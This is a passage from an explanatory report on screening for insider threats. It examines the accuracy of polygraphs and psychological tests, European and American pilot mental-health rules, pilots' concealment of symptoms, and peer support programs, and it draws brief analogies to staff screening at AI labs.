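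Published accuracy figures also tend to come from unusually easy cases. Medical researchers often develop a test on patients who definitely have a disease and have few other conditions that could confuse the result. The test then performs worse when doctors use it on people with milder or more complicated illness. A questionnaire that separates hospital patients with severe depression from healthy volunteers may miss a job applicant who is mildly depressed and wants to hide it.

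For theft and sabotage, the problem is more basic, because researchers cannot assemble a group of future spies to test. Polygraph researchers have mostly tested students, military trainees and other volunteers who committed pretend crimes. Employers who test applicants must also infer future behavior, such as selling secrets, from past behavior, such as drug use. The committee found no explicit, plausible theory connecting the two.

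Retesting works less well than the 20 percent figure suggests if the same thing misleads both tests. In *Building a second-opinion tool for classical polygraph*, Asonov, Krylov and colleagues (2023) used records of 2,094 real screenings at the Russian bank Sberbank to train software that looks for examiners' mistakes. They point out that a second examiner may repeat the first one's error when a case is hard. For example, Sberbank employees could not always be sure that they had never broken an internal rule, because the rules fill hundreds of documents, many of them dozens of pages long. An honest employee with that doubt may well look evasive to any examiner.

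Suppose that, for such reasons, half of the 100 harmless people who failed the example lab's original test also failed the retest. Even if the retest missed no dangerous people, only about 3 percent of those still under suspicion would be dangerous. A lab that planned for 20 percent would have badly overestimated that share.

Even a perfect test at hiring would miss the many insiders who become threats later. Repeating the test every year would catch some of them but also give harmless people more chances to fail. If the test had a specificity of 95 percent and each year's results were independent, about 450 of the example lab's harmless staff would fail at least once in five years. If the errors came from stable traits such as anxiety, fewer people would fail, but the same ones would fail year after year.

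### The case for screening anyway

Screening may deter people without identifying anyone. A thief who expects a thorough examination may apply elsewhere, and an employee who expects to be questioned again next year may decide against selling secrets. Counts of flagged people don't include this benefit. If the prospect of screening kept one of the example lab's two dangerous people from applying, it would halve the danger before the lab tested anyone.

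The National Research Council thought polygraphs probably deter some people. Security officials from several agencies had told its committee that polygraphs revealed more disqualifying behavior than background checks did. But the effect depends on people believing in the test, whether or not it is accurate. The committee found no evidence that people confess more readily during a real polygraph test than when connected to an inactive machine they think is a polygraph. It also found little research on what makes deterrence work, so nobody can reliably estimate the size of the effect.

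Screening may also deter honest people, particularly if they have other job offers and have heard that the test is often wrong. Deterrence probably works best on the least committed, because someone tempted by money is easier to put off than a spy whose employer has prepared them for the test. An employee in the middle of a breakdown may not be weighing the risk of detection at all, and fear of a test may even persuade them to hide the illness. Deterrence is a reasonable argument for modest, visible checks but a weak one for expensive or intrusive tests, since a cheap check that people believe in might deter just as well.

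Another reply is that employers can screen for something more common. Percheron, Prouvost-Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Mental health of airline pilots in France*, surveyed 1,220 pilots anonymously and found that 13.1 percent scored above the threshold for depressive symptoms. The questionnaire they used has a reported sensitivity of 82 percent and specificity of 92 percent. If those figures hold for pilots, about 7 percent of those surveyed were depressed, as were about 43 percent of those the questionnaire flagged. The test is no more accurate than the example lab's, but it is far more useful because depression is about 70 times as common as the danger the lab is looking for.

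That is a good reason to look for depression in order to treat it, but a poor one for suspecting that someone with depression is a spy or saboteur. Screening also depends on honest answers, which are much easier to give in an anonymous survey than in an examination that could end a career.

How the employer responds to a flag matters as much as how often the flag is right. If the example lab dismissed everyone who failed, it would lose about 100 harmless employees along with 1.6 dangerous ones. Offering each of them a confidential hour with a doctor or counselor would take about 100 hours, and some of the harmless people might benefit. *Improving risk prediction accuracy for new soldiers in the U.S. Army* describes a similar approach. Statistical models identify small groups of soldiers who later account for a substantial share of violence and suicidal behavior, and the army could concentrate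 intensive prevention programs on those groups when offering them to everyone would cost too much.

The National Research Council likewise advised agencies to treat a failed polygraph only as grounds for further investigation. But while a psychiatrist can usually establish whether a willing patient is depressed, an investigator has no comparable way to establish that an employee is not a spy. The committee understood that, at the Department of Energy, further inquiries almost always cleared people who had failed a polygraph unless they had confessed. Most of them were surely innocent, but a spy who did not confess would probably have been cleared too.

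## Psychological assessment of pilots: required in Europe, rejected in the United States

In May 2015, about two months after the Germanwings crash, the European and American aviation regulators each convened a group of experts on pilots' mental health. FAA representatives also took part in the European talks, so the two groups knew much the same facts. Europe later required a psychological assessment of new airline pilots, but the United States declined to. Neither wanted repeated in-depth psychological testing of all working pilots.

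### What Europe requires

EASA's task force had 14 senior members from airlines, flight crew associations, medicine and government. In July 2015 EASA sent the European Commission the group's six recommendations:

- Airlines should keep two people in the cockpit at all times, as EASA had advised three days after the crash.
- Every airline pilot should pass a psychological evaluation during training or before entering service, and medical examinations should pay more attention to mental health.
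- Airlines should test pilots for drugs and alcohol, including at random.
- Authorities should check the work of aeromedical examiners more closely and improve their training in psychology.
- National laws should balance patients' confidentiality against public safety, and a European database should make it harder for a pilot refused in one country to apply quietly in another.
- Airlines should set up support and reporting systems for pilots that do not punish those who come forward.

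Flight schools and airlines already gave many applicants a psychological evaluation, but some pilots trained by a route that never included one, and the task force wanted to close that gap. The new requirement extended to every new airline pilot in Europe a check that the Germanwings co-pilot had already passed.

Drug and alcohol testing had even less to do with the Germanwings crash, but the task force had figures to support it. Of 31 fatal airline accidents with a medical cause between 1980 and 2011, 20 had a psychiatric cause, and drugs or alcohol accounted for 60 percent of those. A laboratory can also detect alcohol even if the pilot lies about drinking, whereas most tests of mental state depend on truthful answers.

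*Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/1042* made psychological assessment, support programs and substance testing law in July 2018, and it binds every member state directly. AVweb's *EASA Expands Mental-Health Rules For Pilots* reports that pilots need the assessment before an airline employs them. The task force had left open whether pilots already in service should have one too.

The assessment happens once. It is separate from the medical examination, which an aeromedical examiner repeats once or twice a year, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness, an industry body. The table compares the two as the task force described them.

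| | Psychological assessment | Medical examination |
|---|---|---|
| When | Once, in training or before airline service | Before training, then at regular intervals |
| By whom | A psychologist with aviation expertise | An aeromedical examiner |
| What it covers | Attention, memory, coordination, reaction times, stress tolerance and sometimes personality | Medical history, physical health and a general check of mental health |
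| What happens to the result | The airline confirms that it was satisfactory | The pilot gets a certificate, or the examiner refers the case to a specialist or the licensing authority |

A poor result in the first can therefore lose an applicant a job, while a poor result in the second can stop a pilot from flying for any airline. The task force saw no evidence that repeating the psychological evaluation would add anything, but it suggested that doctors consider periodic psychiatric reviews for pilots who had been mentally ill.

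After a pilot joins an airline, then, mental illness has to be found mainly through the medical examination. European regulators have revised this examination too. Tomasello, Brambati and colleagues (2022) note in *Report on the Review of Diagnostic Measures* that the medical rule on psychological and psychiatric examination is now titled "Mental health". Examiners still get most of their information from the pilot, and the task force acknowledged that examiners miss most conditions that arise between examinations if the pilot does not report them.

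### The doctors' case against routine testing

Much of the medical argument against testing comes from the Aerospace Medical Association, a professional body of about 2,500 doctors, nurses and scientists. It took its position before the Germanwings crash. After the JetBlue captain's breakdown in March 2012, the Association asked 13 specialists, most of them psychiatrists or aerospace physicians, what examiners should do differently. That September it advised the FAA that an extensive psychiatric evaluation at every routine medical would be "neither productive nor cost effective".

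The specialists reasoned that sudden psychosis is rare and that nobody can predict when it will begin. Depression, anxiety and alcohol misuse are much more common, develop in ways a doctor can recognize, and respond to treatment, so the Association wanted examiners to focus on those.

It suggested short sets of questions that fit into an ordinary medical. One of them, the PHQ-4, asks how often in the past two weeks a person has felt nervous, been unable to stop worrying, felt down or lost interest in things. The answers add up to a score between 0 and 12, but any pilot can see which answers keep the score low. The Association recognized this problem and recommended that examiners build trust and offer a "safe zone" for talking about mental health.

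The Association acknowledged that its 2012 advice rested on expert opinion, and the advice cited no trial in which airlines had found deeper testing useless. After Germanwings, the Association reconvened the group, and its president sent the FAA a revised version in September 2015. That version, *Pilot Mental Health* (Belland, 2015), again opposed in-depth testing at routine medicals, but it recommended an initial psychological evaluation for pilots joining an airline and repeated evaluations for pilots with a history of mental illness. The Association thus accepted the main European requirement two months after EASA's task force proposed it.

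Repeated evaluations would have covered the Germanwings co-pilot from 2009 onward. A yearly evaluation held alongside his July 2014 medical exam would have been too early to catch his relapse, which Pinsky and colleagues date to that December. With evaluations every three months, one might have taken place while he was ill.

### The FAA's refusal

The American committee included doctors, airline trade associations and pilots' organizations. The FAA's *Pilot Fitness Aviation Rulemaking Committee Report* (November 2015) advised against making psychological testing compulsory, either when airlines hire pilots or at routine medical examinations. The committee had found no convincing data that it would help.

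The committee based part of its case on a survey of 19 airlines about their new pilots. None reported a pilot who had failed to complete initial training because of mental health problems. Four large airlines could not recall a recent case of a pilot leaving for that reason during probation. At smaller airlines, about 10 percent of new pilots left in the first year, mostly because they failed training, had disciplinary problems or found better pay. Three airlines mentioned pilots who had left because of stress, usually after a family illness or a divorce.

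This is weak evidence that new pilots are mentally well. An airline learns of a pilot's illness only if the pilot discloses it or the symptoms become obvious. The same committee listed reasons pilots keep quiet besides fear for their careers, such as distrusting employers and regulators or not recognizing that they are ill. The survey also covered only the first months of employment.

The committee's better argument was that most American pilots have worked for smaller companies or served in the military before they reach an airline, so supervisors, colleagues and medical examiners have observed them for years. Lufthansa, by contrast, selected the Germanwings co-pilot before he began flight training. A test at entry probably adds more when an employer is choosing among 20-year-olds with no flying record, which may be a reason for the two continents to have different rules.

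The American committee could not find any statistical study that followed pilots hired by different methods and compared their later emotional stability. It therefore saw no basis for saying that psychological evaluations made new pilots better or worse, and the Americans treated this lack of evidence as a reason not to require a test. EASA's task force cited no such study either, but it called the initial evaluation essential, and Europe made it mandatory.

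The committee also pointed out that doctors had detected the Germanwings co-pilot's illness, and that the failure was in not passing the information on. It preferred programs that would make disclosure safer by letting a pilot tell a trained colleague about a problem, stop flying for a while and get treatment.

The FAA adopted this approach in June 2016. Its announcement (FAA, 2016) cited the Aerospace Medical Association's advice against in-depth routine testing but left out the Association's support for an evaluation at entry. The FAA promised more support programs and better training for medical examiners. The committee had found that an examiner might have had as little as three weeks of psychiatry in medical school and two hours in basic examiner training, one of them entirely on substance abuse. According to the Aerospace Medical Association's *Aerospace Mental Health Work Group Report*,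 the FAA later revised its syllabus, and EASA issued new procedures for examiners in January 2019.

Neither change solved the disclosure problem. By May 2024, another group had given the FAA 24 recommendations on mental health. Skift's *The FAA Got Feedback on Pilot Mental Health. Now What?* (2024) describes underreporting as one of the problems that led to them.

### The unions' case, and their interest

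*Mental Health Requirements for Active Pilots* (August 2015), the position of the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), repeats the medical association's 2012 wording almost exactly and adds further objections. The federation called routine evaluation a gross invasion of privacy that could itself cause stress. It also argued that some tests are not valid across cultures and that assessment would create only an "illusion of safety enhancement". Such an illusion is dangerous if managers or colleagues take less notice of a pilot's behavior because the pilot has passed a test.

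Moore (2017), writing in *Germanwings* as head of industrial relations at BALPA, the British pilots' union, said that psychological testing would "almost certainly not" have prevented the Germanwings crash. The record supports this for testing before employment, because both of the co-pilot's illnesses began after Lufthansa had selected him.

The unions have an obvious interest here, because a wrong result could end a member's career. Moore gave this risk as a reason for opposing one of EASA's original proposals, a psychological test for pilots trying to regain medical certificates suspended for psychiatric illness or a drug or alcohol problem. BALPA and the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions across Europe, objected, and EASA dropped the test for pilots returning after psychiatric illness.

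The psychological test EASA dropped was aimed at pilots who, like the Germanwings co-pilot, had been seriously ill. In 2009 it would probably have indicated that he had recovered, as his doctors concluded, so BALPA's claim about Germanwings holds for this test too. But it was more promising as a general way of finding illness than the test EASA kept. Relapse is much more common among people who have been seriously ill than new illness is among healthy applicants, so a larger share of those flagged would have been unwell. The unions could reply that a specialist already reviewed these pilots, and that a questionnaire would add little except another chance of error.

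### What European researchers found about the tests

EASA later paid for a two-year project to look more closely, called MESAFE (Mental Health for Aviation Safety). Deep Blue, a research and consulting company, led it from May 2022. The project's first review, by Tomasello and colleagues, concluded that no psychological test can diagnose a mental disorder by itself. Very few tests have been validated for pilots. The MMPI-2, a long questionnaire about personality and psychological symptoms, does have pilot norms, which show how pilots usually score. Without norms, an examiner cannot tell whether an unusual answer points to illness or is common among pilots.

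A second review, *Report on the Analysis of the Availability of Diagnostic Tests* (Tomasello, Brambati and colleagues, 2023), examined the available tests by type. It found that personality tests cannot diagnose mental disorders and that tests and questionnaires "hardly predict" a pilot's mental health between two medical examinations. It recommended that examiners rely on an interview combined with a mental status examination, in which the doctor looks for disturbances in mood, speech, thought, memory, judgment and other functions. Questionnaires can support the interview but not replace it.

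Interviews depend on the interviewer's judgment, and many aeromedical examiners lack confidence in theirs. EASA's MESAFE project surveyed 102 of them in 2022, and only 27.4 percent said they found it easy to assess the risk from a pilot's mental condition without expert advice. Examiners complained of too little time and training, reluctant applicants, and no access to a pilot's earlier medical records. In June 2025, a year after the project ended, *The Mental Incapacitation Risk Assessment Process (MIRAP)* (Brambati, 2025) still reported that aviation had no specific, validated methods for assessing mental health.

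### A seven-step assessment, with an example

MESAFE proposed a procedure, instead of a new test, for deciding whether a pilot with a mental health problem can fly. The 1 percent rule, which regulators use for heart attacks, works poorly for such problems. It assumes that a pilot loses all ability to function at a random moment, and that this matters only during takeoff and landing, which take up roughly one-tenth of a flight. But a panic attack may leave a pilot partly able to work, and a deliberate crash can begin at cruising altitude.

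*Final Report and Dissemination Event* (Ferraiuolo, Tomasello and colleagues, 2024) sets out the procedure in seven steps. Suppose an airline first officer tells his examiner that he has had two panic attacks since his divorce, both at home. The ratings below are invented to show how the steps fit together.

1. The examiner identifies what might go wrong, using a list of 11 events that includes reduced alertness, hallucinations, suicide and murder-suicide. In this case it is another panic attack. If the examiner found no possible event, the pilot would get his certificate at this point.
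2. The examiner rates how serious the event would be, on a five-point scale from negligible to catastrophic. The captain could take over, but the crew would lose much of its safety margin, so the rating is "major". It might be worse for a pilot who flies alone.
3. The examiner rates how likely the event is within a year, using medical statistics where they exist and clinical judgment where they do not. After two recent attacks, the rating is "occasional", the second-highest of five levels.
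4. A grid combines the two ratings. Suppose that it puts the risk in the unacceptable range.
5. The examiner looks for ways to reduce the risk. The pilot stops flying, begins psychotherapy and agrees to regular appointments.
6. Six months later he has had no more attacks. The examiner lowers the likelihood to "remote", and the grid now shows an acceptable risk.
7. The examiner issues a certificate, perhaps on condition that he flies only with another pilot, and arranges a follow-up.

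This has advantages over grounding people by diagnosis. The examiner considers what a particular pilot might do in a particular job, and the pilot can see why he is off work and what would let him return. A pilot who expects to be assessed this way has less reason to hide a panic attack. But Tomasello and colleagues wanted examiners to use the grid only with help from a mental health professional who knows aviation and someone who understands flight operations, and Brambati lists a shortage of mental health specialists among the problems examiners face.

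The procedure works much less well for deliberate harm. Tomasello and colleagues recommended rating murder-suicide by its probability over a lifetime instead of a year. The severity is catastrophic, but an examiner has almost no basis for estimating the likelihood. If there is roughly one deliberate airline crash per million pilots per year, an average pilot's chance of causing one over a 40-year career is about 1 in 25,000. A history of severe depression may raise that chance, but nobody knows by how much. The examiner therefore has to guess, and entering the guess in the grid doesn't make it more accurate.

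The first step also depends on having information about the pilot. If a pilot discloses nothing, the examiner may find no possible event, and the remaining steps never begin. MESAFE addressed this by also drawing on other information, such as simulator results, past incidents, earlier medical files and reports from mental health specialists. These sources would not have helped with the Germanwings co-pilot, who had no aeromedical examination during his relapse. Tomasello and colleagues also advised examiners to seek such records in cooperation with the pilot, to avoid destroying trust.

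### Whether a test at hiring predicts later conduct

The FAA committee did have one older comparison. In 1999 an earlier advisory group reported to Congress that large American airlines had strong safety records and very few failures in initial training, whatever selection criteria they used. The choice of test may matter little, or the weakest candidates may have dropped out long before applying to a large airline, leaving few differences for the tests to detect.

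In a more promising study under way in 2016, the UK Civil Aviation Authority was following up pilots who had taken personality tests several decades earlier, and the FAA said it would collaborate. Such a study can compare the original scores with later medical and psychiatric records to show whether a personality test predicts depression or alcohol problems. It is very unlikely to show whether the test predicts a deliberate crash, because the rough rate above implies only 0.3 such crashes among 10,000 pilots followed for 30 years.

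Nobody has shown that an assessment at entry detects an intention to cause harm, but it can still be useful for other reasons. Tests of attention, memory or coordination measure abilities a pilot uses on every flight, and a psychologist may notice that an applicant handles pressure badly or cannot work with others. The interview may also reveal a current illness if the applicant is visibly unwell or willing to talk about it.

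An AI lab that copied the European rule would likewise assess recruits before most future insiders had formed any harmful plan. The lab might learn which applicants cope poorly with stress and use that to decide whom to hire or how to support them. Passing the assessment would not justify giving a recruit more access to model weights.

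## Surveys of what pilots hide from their examiners

Several research groups have tried to find out how much pilots leave out at their medical examinations, usually by asking them anonymously.

### How many pilots report symptoms of depression

The best-known survey began within weeks of the Germanwings crash. Wu, Donnelly-McLay and colleagues (2016), in *Airplane pilot mental health and suicidal thoughts*, recruited airline pilots through unions, airlines, newsletters, advertisements and postcards. They described the project as a study of pilots' health in general and kept no record of IP addresses. Between April and December 2015, 3,485 people started the questionnaire and 1,837 finished it.

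The survey included the PHQ-9, a longer questionnaire related to the PHQ-4, which covers nine symptoms of depression over the past two weeks and gives a score from 0 to 27. The researchers counted a score of 10 or more as depression. Of the 1,848 pilots who completed it, 233 (12.6 percent) reached that score. Seventy-five pilots (4.1 percent) had thought during those two weeks about hurting themselves or being better off dead. Most of the 75 chose "several days", the least frequent of the three possible answers. The question also covers a passing wish to be dead, so it does not show how many pilots were close to suicide.

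The 12.6 percent figure is an unreliable estimate of how many pilots are depressed. Wu and colleagues cite a sensitivity and a specificity of 88 percent for the PHQ-9. At that specificity, 12 percent of pilots without depression would reach the threshold, and the true share of depressed pilots would be only about 0.8 percent. If the specificity among pilots were 95 percent, the true share would be about 9 percent. Night flights and jet lag can also affect a healthy pilot's answers to three of the nine questions, which concern sleep, tiredness and appetite.

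Self-selection adds more uncertainty, because pilots who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. Suppose 7 percent of pilots are depressed. If depressed pilots were twice as likely as others to take part, the survey would find 13 percent, and if they were half as likely, it would find less than 4 percent. Wu and colleagues thought an underestimate was more likely, because a depressed pilot might give up on a half-hour questionnaire. But a survey that circulated just after the Germanwings crash may have attracted pilots with something to say about mental health.

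The Aerospace Medical Association responded in the same journal a year later, objecting more to the publicity than to the findings. In *Aerospace medical association letter to the editor*, Scarpa, Sventek and colleagues (2017) welcomed the research and acknowledged that the article had stated its limitations, but complained that the press release had left them out. Wu and colleagues had already defended their method in the article, arguing that airline pilots would answer only if the survey was completely anonymous, and that this was worth the loss of clinical interviews and medical records.

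The French survey by Percheron and colleagues drew on a more clearly defined group of pilots. In September and October 2022, the main French pilots' union emailed the questionnaire to all its members, who make up about 77 percent of the country's employed pilots. Judging by the number of pilots in 2018, roughly one member in five replied. On the survey's depression scale, 8.9 percent of the 1,220 pilots had scores suggesting a depressive disorder. Another 4.2 percent scored above 10, which the researchers called a "confirmed" disorder, although no doctor had examined anyone. In a national survey at about the same time, 15.2 percent of French people in the higher socioeconomic group scored above 10. Depression may therefore be less common among pilots than among comparable professionals, perhaps because medical examinations keep some ill people out of the job. The pilots' rate may also be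 lower because depressed pilots ignored the email.

### Anonymous answers and official records

Records that carry a pilot's name show much less depression.

| Group | How researchers got the figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Air Force pilots, 2001–2006 | Medical records | 0.06% with depression |
| New Zealand airline pilots, 2009–2010 | Health survey that was not anonymous | 1.9% with depression |
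| Airline pilots in many countries, 2015 | Anonymous survey | 12.6% above the threshold |
| French airline pilots, 2022 | Anonymous survey | 13.1% above the lower threshold, 4.2% above the higher |

Wu and colleagues' figure is about 200 times the Air Force's, but concealment cannot explain all of the difference. The Air Force counted recorded cases of depression, while the survey figures come from questionnaires that flag some healthy people. Military pilots are also younger and more heavily selected than airline pilots. The New Zealand figure is a better comparison, and the New Zealand researchers accepted that fear of disqualification had probably made it too low.

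In Wu and colleagues' sample, only 3.1 percent of pilots said they had ever been diagnosed with depression. In the United States, where nearly half of the participants were, about 17 percent of people have major depression at some point in their lives. Either pilots are unusually healthy or many of them are never diagnosed, and the survey cannot show which explanation matters more.

Blood and tissue samples, unlike surveys, don't depend on who chooses to respond. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 61 American pilots who had antidepressants in their bodies when they died in accidents. Some had not reported the drugs at their medical examinations. This is direct evidence that some pilots hide treatment from their examiners, though pilots who die in accidents are not typical of all pilots.

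### What pilots admit to withholding

Some surveys ask pilots directly about concealment, so their results don't depend on how well a questionnaire detects depression. Percheron and colleagues found that 28.3 percent of the French pilots had withheld psychological symptoms from their examiner for fear of losing their medical certificate. A fifth of the pilots skipped the question, and the share was 36 percent among those who answered. The share was much higher among pilots with symptoms.

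| Score on the questionnaire | Withheld symptoms, by depression score | Withheld symptoms, by anxiety score |
|---|---|---|
| No disorder | 30% | 27% |
| Suspected disorder | 60% | 50% |
| "Confirmed" disorder | 78% | 68% |

The highest figure, 78 percent, comes from only 49 pilots, but the pattern is the same for depression and anxiety. Hiding an illness from an examiner could also make a pilot more anxious, which may explain part of the pattern. Either way, the pilots an examiner would most want to identify were the least likely to speak up. Some had found help elsewhere. In the previous year, 114 of the pilots had consulted a psychiatrist or psychologist about a psychological problem, while only 21 had gone to an aeromedical examiner or company doctor.

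*Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots* (Minoretti 2025) reviews surveys by Hoffman and colleagues on whether pilots avoid health care, physical or mental. Of 3,765 American civilian pilots, 56.1 percent had avoided health care because they feared losing their medical certificate, 45.7 percent had sought informal care, and 26.8 percent had withheld or misrepresented information on a health questionnaire. Avoiding doctors may be more common than lying because a pilot who has never seen a doctor about a problem has less to lie about. In Canada, 46 percent of 1,405 pilots had delayed or avoided care for a symptom. These samples were not limited to airline pilots, and pilots with a grievance about the medical system may have been more likely to respond.

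Cross, Wallace and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 pilots from five large American airlines for *Understanding Pilots' Perceptions of Mental Health Issues*. All 21 believed that reporting any mental health problem could threaten their license, whatever the FAA or their airline told them. Seventeen would not use their company's mental health services, even though most thought well of the services. One pilot had not reported seeing a professional with his wife during their divorce. Another advised colleagues to "become John Doe, pay out of pocket, get it fixed, and move on". A third recalled an examiner who read his form and suggested that he check one of his answers before the examination was complete, so some examiners may be helping pilots to hide information.

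Only one of the 21 had used the company's services. After his mother died, he told an employee assistance program that he was depressed and could not sleep, and it gave him time off. He was grateful, but he still worried that someone at the FAA would find out and ground him, so one good experience may not be enough to make a pilot trust the system. Cross and colleagues recruited volunteers from pilots' online forums, so we can't tell from the interviews how common such fears are.

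### Common illness and rare harm

None of these surveys measures how many pilots are dangerous. If the world has 200,000 airline pilots and 4.1 percent of them have thoughts of death or self-harm in any two-week period, as in Wu and colleagues' sample, that would be 8,200 people. At the earlier rough estimate of one deliberate crash per million pilots per year, there would be one such crash every five years. Even if this group caused all of those crashes, each member would have about a 1 in 41,000 chance of causing one in a given year.

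A high rate of concealment is therefore not evidence that many pilots might crash on purpose. It is still a safety problem, because untreated depression can impair concentration and judgment on an ordinary flight. Concealment also keeps from examiners the information they need to notice the rare pilot whose illness is becoming dangerous.

### How an examination removes the candid

An examiner who relies on pilots to report their illnesses finds the pilots who are willing to report them. If reporting an illness ends their careers, the examination removes the candid pilots, while others with the same illness hide it and keep flying.

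Suppose an airline has 1,000 pilots, of whom 70 are depressed, and an examiner can identify depression only if the pilot admits to it. Under a harsh rule, disclosure usually ends a career, and 20 percent of the depressed pilots disclose, which is close to the French result for pilots with the highest depression scores. Under a mild rule, disclosure leads to a few months of paid treatment and usually a return to flying, and 60 percent disclose, though that figure is a guess.

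| | Harsh rule | Mild rule |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed pilots who disclose | 14 | 42 |
| Depressed pilots who hide it and keep flying | 56 | 28 |
| Depression rate in the official records | 1.4% | 4.2% |

Under the harsh rule, the airline loses 14 pilots who told the truth, and every depressed pilot still flying has hidden the illness. Twice as many pilots fly with a hidden illness as under the mild rule, but the official records look three times better, so a regulator who compared the rules by recorded illness would wrongly choose the harsh rule.

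The harsh rule may also become less effective over time, as pilots hear what happened to the 14 and fewer of them disclose the following year. Some also stop seeing doctors because treatment creates a record, so the illnesses the rule was meant to keep out of the cockpit can last longer.

A lenient rule is also risky, because some pilots who return to work will fall ill again, as the Germanwings co-pilot did. Barring him permanently in 2009 would have prevented the crash if he had still disclosed his hospital stay, but he might well have hidden it if he had expected to be banned permanently.

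Nobody knows how much more pilots would disclose if disclosure did less harm to their careers. Among the French pilots, 54.0 percent said they would report symptoms if a procedure guaranteed no effect on their careers, and 15.4 percent said they would not. The rest did not answer. But saying this in a survey is easier than disclosing symptoms to an examiner, and no regulator could offer that guarantee, because some illnesses make a pilot unfit to fly. A realistic reform would offer treatment, income during leave and a predictable way back to work, and it would probably persuade fewer than 54 percent of pilots to report symptoms.

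An AI lab faces the same choice when an employee admits to being in trouble. If the lab permanently ends the employee's access, it removes someone who was honest about the problem and teaches colleagues to keep quiet. Temporary limits on access, with help and a route back, would give the next person more reason to speak, though they would not make a spy confess.

### Attempts to make disclosure cheaper

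In the United States, disclosing a mental health problem can still keep a pilot from flying for months. Applicants for a medical certificate must list all mental health treatment from the past three years, according to Minoretti. A pilot who starts one of the approved antidepressants must be free of symptoms on a constant dose for six months before the FAA will consider a special issuance, a certificate for people with a normally disqualifying condition. Changing the drug or dose later may ground the pilot for another three months.

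In late 2023 the FAA set up the expert committee that later gave it the 24 recommendations on mental health. The committee found that about 20 percent of those who report a mental health problem are initially disqualified, and that approval to use an antidepressant can take more than a year, according to Reuters' *US Senate approves legislation to address pilot, air traffic control mental health* (2026).

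About 80 percent of pilots who report a problem are not disqualified at the outset, which suggests that pilots may overestimate the danger of disclosure. But pilots with mild problems may be the most willing to report them, in which case a pilot with a serious illness would face worse odds. Delay is also a serious hardship for a pilot who cannot work, even if the FAA eventually approves them. Senator John Hoeven's office, in *Mental Health in Aviation Act*, attributes part of the problem to the FAA's very small psychiatric staff.

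Hoeven, a Republican, and Tammy Duckworth, a Democrat, are the Senate sponsors of a bill to change this. They named it after John Hauser, a student pilot at the University of North Dakota who killed himself by crashing his plane. In letters to his parents, Hauser wrote that he was torn between getting better and keeping his license, and he asked them to get the FAA to change its rules. Duckworth described the letters to senators, and the Miami Herald reported on them.

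The House of Representatives passed its version in September 2025. The Senate unanimously passed an amended one on September 24, 2026. Ryan (2026), in *Senate Passes Pilot Mental Health Bill*, describes what it would require:

- The FAA would have 18 months to update its medical certification rules.
- It would regularly review whether to accept more medications and treatments, and whether specially trained examiners could issue more certificates without sending cases to headquarters.
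- It would have two years to adopt the applicable recommendations of its expert committee or explain to Congress why it had rejected them.
- Congress would authorize up to $15 million a year through fiscal 2028 to train more examiners, including psychiatrists, and reduce the backlog.

The House bill, published on GovInfo, also sets aside $1.5 million a year for a public information campaign, partly to build trust with pilots. The campaign could matter as much as the medical rules, because pilots who have heard only about ruined careers may not learn that the rules have improved. The House must vote on the Senate's amended bill before it can become law, and news outlets had reported no such vote by early December 2026.

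Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Gives AMEs More Authority on Mental Health Medical Renewals* that since August 2026 the FAA has let aeromedical examiners renew special issuance certificates for some pilots with anxiety, depression and related conditions. This spares pilots who have already disclosed a problem from repeated waits. It helps less for a pilot deciding whether to disclose for the first time, because the new authority covers only renewals. In October, FAA officials outlined further plans to reduce the backlog and simplify the requirements for certain conditions, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Outlines Plans to Streamline Pilot Medical Certification*.

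It is too soon to know whether any of this has made pilots more open, because the August change is only a few months old. A rise in reported depression would not prove that they were, since it could also mean that more pilots were ill. The FAA would need to regularly repeat an anonymous survey and compare the results with its own records. If the anonymous rate stayed level while the recorded rate rose toward it, pilots would be hiding less.

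## Peer support programs: how they work and what evaluations have found

Since February 2021, Europe's rule on support programs, CAT.GEN.MPA.215, has required airlines to give all their pilots, including those on agency contracts, access to a program that helps with any problem that might make them less safe to fly. The rationale is that a pilot who would never confide in a medical examiner might still talk to another pilot. The program must not punish pilots for using it and must protect their data. The rule is two paragraphs long, and most of the detail is in EASA's guidance.

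The fullest practical account is *Pilot Peer Support Programmes* (2020), a guide from the European Pilot Peer Support Initiative (EPPSI). EPPSI is a group of pilots, aviation doctors and psychologists who promote these programs. The guide draws on established programs, such as the German foundation Stiftung Mayday, which dates from 1994, and a British Airways program launched in 2017. It therefore describes how a good program should work, and an average one may work much less well.

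### A case from first contact to referral

Suppose a first officer has failed a simulator check. He is sleeping badly and dreads the retest, but he is afraid to tell his examiner. He opens the program's website at home and asks for a call within 24 hours. EPPSI advises airlines to keep the site off company servers so that pilots don't suspect managers of watching who visits it.

The website sends a text message to all the program's peers, and one of them takes the case, usually within an hour or two. She is a working pilot who has three or four days of initial training and holds no position in management or the union. She gets paid time for training but takes cases as a volunteer. She texts him to arrange a call, which lets him choose when to talk. On the phone she explains that the conversation is confidential, and then mostly listens. Her job is to help him work out what is wrong and what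 he could do about it, without giving him a solution. Pilots can find this difficult because solving problems quickly is a large part of their job.

A mental health professional, usually a psychologist, trains the peers and advises them by phone during a case. In a small program, the psychologist normally doesn't speak to the pilot. The first officer can talk to a peer who knows what a failed check feels like, and the peer can ask the psychologist whether his insomnia sounds like ordinary worry or the start of an illness.

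According to EPPSI, 70 to 80 percent of cases need no help beyond the peer. If the first officer needs more, he might see a doctor or therapist, take time off, or get help with a problem like debt or a failing marriage. Time off is the most common of these. The peer tells him what leave the airline allows, but the first officer requests it himself. The program contacts the airline only if he agrees.

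A pilot who uses a peer support program still has a legal duty to consult an aeromedical examiner if his health makes him less fit to fly. The program can make that conversation less frightening, but it cannot protect his medical certificate. EASA's guidance therefore suggests that airlines offer other work to pilots who can't return to flying and limit their financial losses, for example with the kind of insurance the Germanwings co-pilot had struggled to buy.

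### When the program can break confidentiality

Now suppose that the first officer never contacts the program, but a captain who flies with him is worried about how much he drinks on nights away from home. EPPSI suggests six steps:

1. The captain calls the program and describes the problem to a peer.
2. The peer encourages the captain to speak to the first officer directly and advises on how to do it.
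3. If the captain is unwilling, the peer informs the psychologist, who decides whether to act or to wait for further reports.
4. If the psychologist decides to act, a peer calls the first officer without naming the captain. A convincing explanation closes the case. If he admits to a problem, the program helps him as it would anyone else.
5. If he denies the problem but cannot explain the concern, the psychologist may call him. If he still refuses help, and the psychologist believes he may endanger a flight, the psychologist can break confidentiality.
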